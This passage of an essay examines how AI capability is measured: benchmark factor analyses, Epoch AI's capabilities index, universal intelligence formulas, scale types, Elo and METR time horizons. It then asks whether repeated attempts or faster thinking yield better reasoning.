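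Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to a wider collection of benchmarks. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. A much smaller second component was on the borderline of what chance could produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at long computer tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, which had focused on coding agents. The second component therefore looks like a result of Anthropic's priorities, like the gap between coding and pictures in the invented table.

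### Did reasoning models break up the factor?

Krakauer asked whether the general factor had changed over time. He analysed the models of each period separately, using four benchmarks that covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programs.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
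| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with the first reasoning models. Krakauer's explanation is that the leading companies had all been scaling up much the same recipe, so their models improved at everything together, until they began to specialise. He suggests a second factor was emerging that separated models good at long chains of reasoning from those good at recall.

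The samples are far too small to establish this, as Krakauer warns. Four models can differ from each other in at most three independent directions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. Parallel analysis is impossible with so few models, and it found no second factor in the earlier periods. The fall could also have happened because nearly every new model gets close to full marks on school arithmetic, so the remaining differences are mostly chance and don't correlate with other scores. Zhu's larger 2026 sample, with harder benchmarks, shows little sign that the general factor is breaking up.

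Krakauer also removed the first component and found that the remaining differences between models were mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence of trade-offs, in which models gain in one ability by losing in another. But the calculation produces negative correlations almost automatically. When five benchmarks contribute about equally to the first component, a model that scores above its overall level on one must score below it, on average, on the others. If the remaining differences are also equally large on each benchmark, the average correlation must be exactly −0.25, so an average of −0.24 is not evidence of a trade-off. The groupings are more informative, because competition mathematics and PhD-level science still correlated positively at 0.59.

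### How Epoch AI puts models on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known attempt to give each model a single number. The main practical difficulty is that most models have not been tested on most benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), using 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. They filled the gaps by using overlaps between models. If a recent model shares an easy benchmark with an old model and a hard benchmark with a new one, the old and new models can be placed on the same scale even though they have no benchmark in common.

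The equation comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

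| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best reproduce the actual scores. By mid-2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to produce convenient numbers, which doesn't establish whether one point means the same amount of capability all along the scale.

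The equation allows each model only one capability, so the index assumes a common factor and cannot prove that one exists. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully capture what a model can do, but they defend the assumption because it works well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number accounted for 81% of the variation on average. They also concede that the result depends on how the tests are divided. Arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same.

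The index's errors often reflect a model's speciality. Claude models did better than predicted at fixing faults in real software but worse on a benchmark that uses images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude's advantage in software had lasted through most generations. Its weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since the mathematics scores of two recent versions, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, were within one point of their general scores.

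Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales these separate scores for mathematics and software to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The scores can therefore show that one company's models are unusually good at software, but not whether AI as a whole is improving faster in software than in mathematics.

### What happens when people join the scale

The index compares models only with each other. In 2026 researchers outside Epoch AI added human test-takers, and could fit everyone on one scale only by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy. Most people get nearly every ARC-AGI puzzle right but do no better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Many models do the opposite. Under the equation, a higher capability means a higher expected score on every benchmark, whatever the benchmark's slope. A single capability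 number therefore can't fit both results, because people would need a higher number than these models to match the puzzle scores and a lower one to match the exam scores.

Their alternative, from August 2026, gives every test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark draws on the four in different proportions, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. They also tried a version in which a test-taker needs every ability at once, as in process overlap theory, but could not compute a stable solution. The test-takers included nine groups of people, ranging from average adults to committees of experts.

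| Ability | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group |
| Long tasks on a computer | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question-and-answer tests | Unknown, because no leading model had taken them |

The models' lead in science partly reflects their breadth of knowledge. An exam that covers all of chemistry favours a system that has read about all of it, and chemists with PhDs scored only 43% on one such test. The lead therefore doesn't show that the models were better scientists than every human group.

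The human comparisons are also much less certain than they appear in the table. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, so the researchers had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs of the calculation placed the human groups differently, with the best models still below the average person on abstract puzzles. The choice of four abilities is therefore provisional, but the contradiction that rules out a single scale does not depend on that choice.

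### Easy for people, hard for models

The most extreme recent example is *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), which tested six leading models on 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting separate regions or tangled loops, with five examples of each. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, although it was very good at reasoning and coding. The study did not include the models that led the field in December 2026, which may do better.

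As in studies of people, a factor reflects only abilities that vary among those tested, so a failure like this barely affects it. One factor can therefore account for most of the variation between models even if every model has the same strange weakness compared with people. This is the main reason the factor studies do not refute Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence".

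Haznitrama and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by adapting three tests that psychologists use with patients. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to reopen boxes needlessly. On one version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when shown a picture of the boxes and 0.99 when also given a text description that added no information. It could evidently plan the search but had trouble reading the picture. Eleven people did about equally well with pictures and text. On text versions of the tests, the best models matched or exceeded people.

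Ten models' combined scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, so the general factor appears here as well. The exception was a set of picture puzzles in which the model must find the missing piece of a pattern. The correlation there was only 0.09, but with about ten models, the true correlation could easily be moderate.

A model may also have an ability but use it unreliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark from November, consists of elementary tasks that people find easy and that models from several companies fail. It compares how often a model succeeds at least once in four attempts with how often it succeeds in all four. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly on each independent attempt. It will almost certainly succeed at least once in four attempts, but it will succeed in all four only 66% of the time.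 An ordinary score of 90% could describe this model or one that always answers nine in ten questions correctly and always fails the rest, but only the second model clearly lacks an ability.

### Why scores might rise together

Test scores can share a common factor without depending on a common ability, as Thomson showed with dice. The factor could also arise because later models are better at everything. If a researcher tested five-year-olds and adults together, vocabulary would correlate with shoe size because both increase with age. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its own figures, since a model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any benchmark.

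Researchers can partly correct for this by analysing only how far each model is above or below the trend for its release date. When Krakauer did so with 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu found a fall from 74.5% to 59.6% of the variation that the benchmarks share, but the margin of error included no fall. Release date is therefore part of the explanation, but a large common factor remains among models of similar age.

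Models of the same age can still differ enormously in size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for the number of weights. Zhu reports that adjusting for size in Kearns's data reduced the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. This is a problem for anyone trying to measure a distinct mental capacity, but much less of one for the scaling view, which predicts that larger models will be better at most things. However, the companies that build the largest models can also afford the best data and the most extra training in each subject, so these correlations cannot show that size alone produced the improvement.

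Shared training data may also explain the correlation, since most models learn from overlapping collections of text. If pupils all studied the same encyclopedia, and some got much further through it than others, their marks in chemistry and history would correlate even if the two subjects had no skill in common. The factor would then measure how much a model has absorbed, which fits Ilić and Gignac's doubts about calling it intelligence.

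A collection of benchmarks that leaves out tasks unfamiliar to models will also make their abilities look more uniform. Most of the benchmarks set written questions with answers that a computer can check, and companies know which ones customers look at. Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had been tested on it. The creative tasks in *AGC-Bench* are some evidence that the factor extends beyond the usual tests, but they do not involve acting in the physical world or looking closely at a picture.

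All of these explanations probably contribute, and none of them rules out a shared ability. The data support the claim that models that do better on some commonly tested tasks tend to do better on most of the others, but not the stronger claim that developers have found one underlying ability and are increasing it.

### Training one ability and testing another

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. AlphaGo, which could only play Go, looked like a product of the contingent world. Early language models looked more like products of the deep one, because training them to predict ordinary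 text made them better than specialised programs at many language tasks.

One way to distinguish them is to predict scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis. Zhu did this for four benchmarks of professional and practical work. A simple average of a model's other scores accounted for 77% of the variation. A representation with three factors accounted for 81%, but this advantage disappeared when Zhu used a different family of statistical methods. The simple average predicted scores well, but this was not a test of whether learning spreads, because the other scores included the remaining work benchmarks and developers may have trained their models for all of them.

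An experiment would be more convincing. A developer could make two copies of a model, give one extra training in mathematics alone, and test both on contract law, medical diagnosis and picture puzzles. The copies would have the same age, size and original training data, so none of these could explain a difference in their scores. The tests would need to be unlike anything in the extra training. Epoch AI notes that this is hard for outsiders to arrange, because they do not know what a company's models were trained on.

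If the copy with more mathematics also became clearly better at law and diagnosis, that would be strong evidence for a shared ability. Developers could then expect progress even on tasks for which they had no training data. If it improved only at mathematics, the many-abilities view would be right about how models learn. The scaling view could still hold, at greater expense, because a company with enough money can collect data and train for one subject after another, but abilities that are hard to practise or score would fall behind. If the gains spread to physics and programming but not to law or pictures, that would suggest a small number of broad abilities, and a forecaster would have to estimate progress in each separately.

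## Can intelligence be measured in units?

A common factor can rank AI models, but a ranking alone can't support claims such as "twice as intelligent" or "growing exponentially". Suppose the best models of four successive years score 10, 20, 40 and 80 on some index. The scores double every year, which looks exponential. But if the scores show only that each model beats the last, labels of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would be equally valid, and the same progress would look steady. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) raises this fairly serious objection to the idea of runaway intelligence as a "quibble", noting that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

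### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science asked a committee whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its members still disagreed in 1940, largely about what "measure" meant. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens suggested sorting scales by how much we can conclude from their numbers. Apart from numbers used only as labels, like those on football shirts, he distinguished three types.

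| Scale | What the numbers establish | Example | Changes that lose no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Which of two things has more | Mohs scale of mineral hardness | Any that keeps the order |
| Interval | Also which differences are equal | Degrees Celsius | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant |
| Ratio | Also how many times more | Kelvin | Multiplying by a positive number |

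The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of about 1.6. In kelvins, which start from absolute zero, they are about 333 and 303, so the first object is only about 10% hotter. Comparing differences is more reliable, since the step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

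Stevens placed intelligence tests among the "ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales". Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, explains how traditional IQ tests get their intervals. Testers rank people by total score, then fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The gaps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal because testers chose that curve, not because anyone has found that they represent the same difference in intelligence.

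Some quantities related to intelligence, such as speed of thought, have proper units. But as Lewis says, thinking twice as fast does not make someone twice as clever. Learning a thousand extra words also does not mean the same to someone who knows 2,000 as to someone who knows 30,000.

### One formula for every possible mind

The most developed attempt at a universal scale comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn the definition into a formula:

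Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. The sum runs over every environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe, provided the total reward is limited.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
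- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment receives. Each extra bit of program halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which count most towards its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

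Legg and Hutter's measure gives a low score to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, because it can only play chess. A crude program that remembers which actions have worked well scores higher, since it learns a little in almost every environment. The measure ignores how much computation an agent uses, so two agents that always respond identically get the same score even if one thinks a thousand times faster. Legg and Hutter defend this by imagining a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person, arguing that nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

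The difficulty is that K depends on program length, which varies with the language the program is written in, or more exactly with the "reference machine" that runs it. A toy version with two agents and three environments shows what can happen, though real programs would be much longer.

| Environment | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
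| Pressing two buttons alternately | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1/2 (1 bit) | 1/8 (3 bits) |
| Guessing a biased coin | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) |
| Finding the way out of a maze | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) |

On machine 1, agent A scores 0.9/2 + 0.3/4 + 0.2/8 = 0.55 and agent B scores 0.51, so A is more intelligent. On machine 2, A scores 0.29 and B scores 0.70, so B is more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

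Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change the ranking. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple. A change of machine can lengthen the shortest program for any environment by no more than a fixed number of bits, but even 20 extra bits would divide an environment's weight by about a million.

### How far the choice of machine matters

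*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how severe this problem can be. It uses AIXI, Hutter's theoretical perfect agent, which considers every environment it might face, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but by definition it gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine.

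In one possible environment, the reward depends only on the agent's first action. It is 0 for ever if that action is the one AIXI would take, and 1 for ever otherwise. Leike and Hutter proved that some reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight, say 99.9%. Under that machine AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can come as close as one likes to the maximum score under some reference machine. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

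Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and choosing one would be like setting an exam in which one trick question carried 99.9% of the marks. But nobody has managed to define a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate each other, but proved that the averaging he needed has no solution. Requiring a machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine still leaves someone to choose the standard. The result doesn't show that reasonable machines would give conflicting rankings in every case, but it does show that the formula cannot produce a ranking until someone has made a choice that the mathematics leaves open. Chilson and Schwitzgebel found much the same problem in weighting human abilities.

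One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on some, in which case it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else. Dominance is possible only on a narrower list of tasks, which someone has to choose.

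The measure is also hard to use. No program can calculate K exactly, so a practical test can only approximate the measure, perhaps by trying the agent in randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness (2011) attempted this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and described building such a test as "not straightforward". Even an exact score would be an average reward. An agent whose score rises from 0.2 to 0.4 earns twice as much reward, but whether it is twice as intelligent depends on how we define intelligence.

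### A ceiling that one can stretch to infinity

Since AIXI has the highest possible score, intelligence on this measure has an upper bound, as skill at noughts and crosses or chess does. Hutter asked whether such a bound would rule out an intelligence explosion. He imagined a series of chess programs whose intelligence, I, rises steadily from 0 and reaches 1, perfect play, at time 1. Nothing explodes. But suppose someone measures the same programs by 1/(1 − I) instead:

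| I | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 − I) | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | infinite |

The new scale keeps the programs in the same order, but a steady rise on the original scale becomes a rise to infinity in a finite time. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, because adding 0.001 seems a tiny improvement anywhere on it. But he also suggests that among nearly perfect agents a tiny lead might decide which ones survive, as a split second can decide a race. Someone who cared mainly about who wins might therefore prefer the new scale.

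A theoretical maximum is little help in estimating how far machines could surpass human intelligence. If people were already close to that maximum, even a vastly faster society of machines would be only modestly more intelligent, and Hutter thinks people could follow its affairs by watching a recording in slow motion. Walsh sees no reason to assume the maximum is either near human intelligence or far above it.

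Progress could also stop well below the maximum. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several ceilings at different heights. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could lose a game whose rules favoured its opponent. A lower ceiling is the best that anyone could achieve with the resources of one solar system, in a galaxy of about 200 billion stars. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may waste much of the computation it uses. Training data may be missing for some skills, and the first self-improving system may have flaws that its successors never overcome. People who expect an intelligence explosion to end in a perfectly rational mind are assuming that none of these lower ceilings stops it first.

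### Chess ratings

Chess players already have something that looks like a unit. Under the Elo system, a player's expected score against an opponent, counting a draw as half a point, is:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating)/400))

A player rated 400 points above the opponent should score 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%, which is ten points for every one the opponent gets. Each additional 400 points multiplies these odds by ten, so they are 100 to 1 with a gap of 800 points and 1,000 to 1 with a gap of 1,200.

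Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic number, a player's "strength". Strength is defined so that the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. If a program gains 100 Elo points every year, its strength grows by about 78% a year. People who say that chess programs improve linearly and people who say they improve exponentially can both be right, because the same progress is linear in Elo and exponential in strength.

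Strength is a true ratio scale, because doubling it doubles a player's odds against everyone. But it measures winning, and the odds of winning depend on the contest as well as the contestants. Lewis gives the example of Alice, who is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can reliably detect a 1% difference will nearly always hire Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose almost at random. Alice's odds differ enormously between the two employers even though her productivity is the same. In chess, the best programs never lose to people, largely because people eventually blunder and the programs don't. The programs' odds of winning are therefore practically infinite, but few players would call them infinitely better at chess.

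### The curve behind an index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is built in a similar way, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Lewis argues that its intervals come from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes between capability and benchmark scores. On that curve, with the slope set to 1, a model gains one unit by going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark, or from 88% to 95%. If the true relation were a straight line, the second gain would be less than a third of the first. Epoch's researchers found that a straight line with flat ends fitted the scores about as well as the S-curve, with both accounting for roughly 87% of the variation, so the scores are little help in choosing between them.

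Lewis accepts that a different curve would change the details more than the overall picture. The index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models, but a ranking would be a bad measure of progress. The top rank would rise by one if a company released one very strong model, but by a hundred if it reached the same ability through a hundred small upgrades.

His more serious worry is that the benchmarks change along with the models. The method assumes that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, which may be stretched or shifted. Without that assumption, the scores only rank the models. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models more sharply, with slopes about one and a half times as steep on average as those of earlier ones, and many of them test the kind of reasoning at which new models excel. Some of the index's faster rise since the first reasoning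 models could therefore come from the tests. Lewis calls his evidence for this far from conclusive, and Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in two of the three other measures it checked. Still, the intervals can be strange. In an early version of the index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the later step less impressive.

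### Hours as a unit

The time horizon, developed by the AI evaluation organisation METR, seems to avoid these problems because its unit is the hour. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve to the model's results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^α)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, α sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds on half its attempts. For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and an α of 1, the chance of success is 80% on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour task.

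Hours are a ratio scale, so "twice the time horizon" has a clear meaning, but reading it as "twice as capable" leads to odd results. By METR's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to the horizon, this upgrade would have been a greater advance than all of computing history up to Opus 4.5. Counting doublings gives a more believable result. The upgrade was about 1.3 doublings, while getting from a one-minute horizon to 293 minutes took more than eight.

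Lewis suspects that the exponential trend reflects people as much as machines. The time someone needs for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for that person, so a steady gain in ability would produce an exponential gain in hours. The hours also depend on who is being timed. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the outside testers at tasks taken from METR's work. Better results can also lower the estimate. When someone altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed all the short tasks it had failed, its estimated horizon fell by about a quarter because the fitted curve became steeper.

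Ord compares the time horizon to an engineer's "mean time between failures", the average time a system runs before something goes wrong. If a system gets each task right with probability R, the average number of tasks up to and including its first failure is 1/(1 − R). This is Hutter's stretched scale, with reliability in place of intelligence. The average is 100 tasks at 99% reliability and 1,000 at 99.9%. At 100% it is infinite, but this only means that the system makes no mistakes on those tasks. An infinite time horizon would similarly mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task that METR sets, at any length. The system might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computation.

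### Conclusions that survive a change of scale

Comparison is still possible. If one model scores higher than another on a given scale, it still does after any rescaling that keeps the order. People can often rank large gaps as well. Lewis observes that, even without a unit of democracy, most people would agree that the United States is further from North Korea in democracy than from Iceland. Judgements like this can rule out some absurd scales for AI, but they don't settle whether progress is speeding up.

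Ord found that if growth reaches infinity by some finite date on one measure, it also does so on any "similar" measure. He calls two measures similar if whenever either one grows without limit, the other does too. Suppose a measure of capability is 1/(10 − t), where t is the time in years. It equals 1 after 9 years, 10 after 9.9 and 100 after 9.99. Its base-10 logarithm is only 0, 1 and 2 at those times, but it also passes every finite level before year 10. However, growth can be faster than exponential on a measure without being so on its logarithm.

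Hutter's two chess scales are not similar, since one stops at 1 and the other has no limit. The same is true of reliability and mean time between failures. For such cases, Ord borrows a distinction from physics between infinities that come from the choice of coordinates and infinities that don't. The equations Karl Schwarzschild published for a black hole in 1916 contained an infinity at its edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the coordinates he had used. The infinity at the centre remained when they changed coordinates. A forecast in which some measure of AI goes to infinity may contain either kind. A system with unlimited computation, for instance, might solve every problem with a checkable answer and still be worse than people at work that nobody knows how to score.

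Ord's condition is more useful for testing theories than for reading graphs. He isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, and he warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth towards one unless the shape of the curve is known.

Researchers may eventually find better units for intelligence. Early thermometers had a similar problem, because mercury and alcohol expand differently as they warm and so gave slightly different scales. Lewis credits the eventual success in measuring temperature to a long exchange between theory and measurement, and accepts that AI research could go the same way. But people's early intuitions about heat agreed far more than their intuitions about AI do now.

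For now, he recommends asking about specific things in their own units. An insurer might want to know whether a system can settle 99 claims in 100 correctly, for less than £2 each, by next June. The insurer can answer that in claims, pounds and months without knowing how intelligent the system is.

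## Does faster or longer thinking become better thinking?

Thinking time can be measured in hours even if intelligence has no proper unit, so researchers can ask what an extra hour of thinking achieves. The best-known thought experiments on this question are about dogs.

### Fast dogs and genius dogs

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, asked readers to imagine being held prisoner at home by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Five years of the prisoner's planning would take less than three minutes of the captors' time, and he had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. He called a mind that thinks as people do, only faster, "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be something more, though he found it hard to say what. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run at high speed, which would still lack any human insight after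 a thousand years.

Vinge also doubted that a mind could keep using extra time unless it grew. After a few thousand years, he wrote, it "would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person". A mind running at a million times human speed would live through three thousand years in about a day.

Walsh used the dog example to argue against runaway machine intelligence, writing that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. He accepts that faster computers have helped AI, mainly by letting systems learn from more data. But human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and he is not convinced that a higher clock speed can replace them. The dog is a good counterexample to the idea that speed is always enough, but it is weaker evidence about minds that can read, take notes and notice their own mistakes, because people already expect a dog to fail however fast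 it thinks.

In a posted message, *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) described how dogs might perform like geniuses. A Turing machine does everything by repeating a few simple operations, such as reading a symbol, changing it and moving along a tape. A trainer would teach these operations to twenty poodles, with coloured lights as the input and a push of the paw as the output. Engineers would then copy the dogs' brains into a gigantic computer, where the virtual dogs would run back and forth along a virtual tape that held their instructions. Because bored dogs make mistakes, each step would follow the majority's answer, and any dog that disagreed would get a virtual electric shock. The program on the tape could be a general learning algorithm or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

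Vinge and Bostrom can both be right, because Vinge's dog thinks its own thoughts, while Bostrom's dogs only carry out the steps of a program. Like transistors, they don't need to understand the result. All the intelligence is in the program, and speed only lets it finish in a reasonable time. Bostrom made a similar point about people. Anyone with enough scrap paper, time and patience can work through any program by hand, so a sped-up person could be a superintelligence if given the right program.

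Finding that program is the hard part. An AI model that writes out its reasoning already has a place to record intermediate steps. To think better with more time, it must also be able to use that time to develop methods it did not start with, as mathematicians sometimes do and dogs do not.

### Speeding up the thinker or its surroundings

Hutter analysed what changes when a thinker, its surroundings or both run faster. The table works out his three cases for a tenfold increase.

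| What runs ten times as fast | Thinking time for each new piece of information | New information for each hour of thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The thinker | Ten times as much | A tenth as much |
| The surroundings | A tenth as much | Ten times as much |
| Both | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Speeding up the surroundings is equivalent to slowing down the thinker, but it does not necessarily leave the thinker worse off. Hutter gives the example of someone with very slow colleagues. If they answered questions ten times as fast, that person would know more before making each decision but have less time to think it over. Speeding up the thinker does the opposite, giving more time to think about each decision but less new information to base it on. Hutter suspects that both kinds of gain are limited. A slow thinker can use only so much information, and there may also be a limit to how much anyone can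 work out from a fixed amount of it.

Many AI programs are "anytime algorithms", which can give an answer whenever someone stops them and usually give a better one if they run for longer. With unlimited computation, some of them find the best possible solution to a well-defined search or planning problem. On more realistic learning problems, according to Hutter, they level off before reaching the best possible solution.

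Mathematics is a good field for studying the effect of thinking time alone. A mathematician who knows the problem and the literature needs little else from the outside world, while researchers in most other sciences have to wait for experiments.

### Three hundred attempts

The simplest way to spend extra computation is to try again. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and somebody can tell a right answer from a wrong one. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

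1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.01, then 300 attempts give a 95% chance of success.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 0 | no number is enough |

More thinking most clearly amounts to better thinking when a system can make many attempts and discard the failures. A system that is right 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of finding at least one right answer in 300 independent attempts. A customer who sees only the final answer cannot easily distinguish it from a system that is right 95% of the time on a single attempt. One fast machine can make the attempts in a row, or 300 copies can make one each. Neither helps if the system has no chance of succeeding on any attempt, as in Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at very high speed, which he doubted would ever produce human insight.

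Hard problems often need several ideas at once, which makes a successful attempt much less likely. If a proof needs five ideas and the system has a one-in-ten chance of finding each, a complete attempt succeeds on average once in 100,000 tries. If the system can recognise each good idea, it can keep that idea and move on to the next, so it needs only about ten tries per idea, or fifty altogether. The ability to judge a half-finished argument is part of the quality of thought, and here it helps as much as a two-thousandfold increase in speed.

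### Choosing among the answers

All of this depends on being able to check the answers. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, 300 attempts produce about three right answers and 297 wrong ones. Without a check, an answer picked at random from these is still right only 1% of the time. Even a fairly good check may be too weak. If it accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the answers it accepts will be wrong, no matter how many attempts are made.

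A common substitute is to choose the most frequent answer among many attempts. This works if the model gives the right answer more often than any other. But if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the most frequent answer among a thousand attempts will almost certainly be wrong, so a single attempt would be more reliable.

Bostrom's poodles could rely on voting because, as he noted, they would not all get bored at the same moment. If each of the twenty dogs makes a mistake on one step in ten, independently of the others, more than half of them will be wrong on the same step less than once in a million steps. But voting can't correct a mistake that all the dogs make, such as misreading the same light.

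AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Copies of a single model have even more in common.

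The mathematician Najib Idrissi takes this into account in his research. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), he describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models and asking them to find what is wrong with it. Their objections often save him time, but he does not treat their agreement as conclusive, and he reads the argument critically himself. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a research problem that models had not solved. The problem's author thinks they go wrong by making a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. If he is right, a thousand copies of a model that all made this assumption would reach the same wrong answer.

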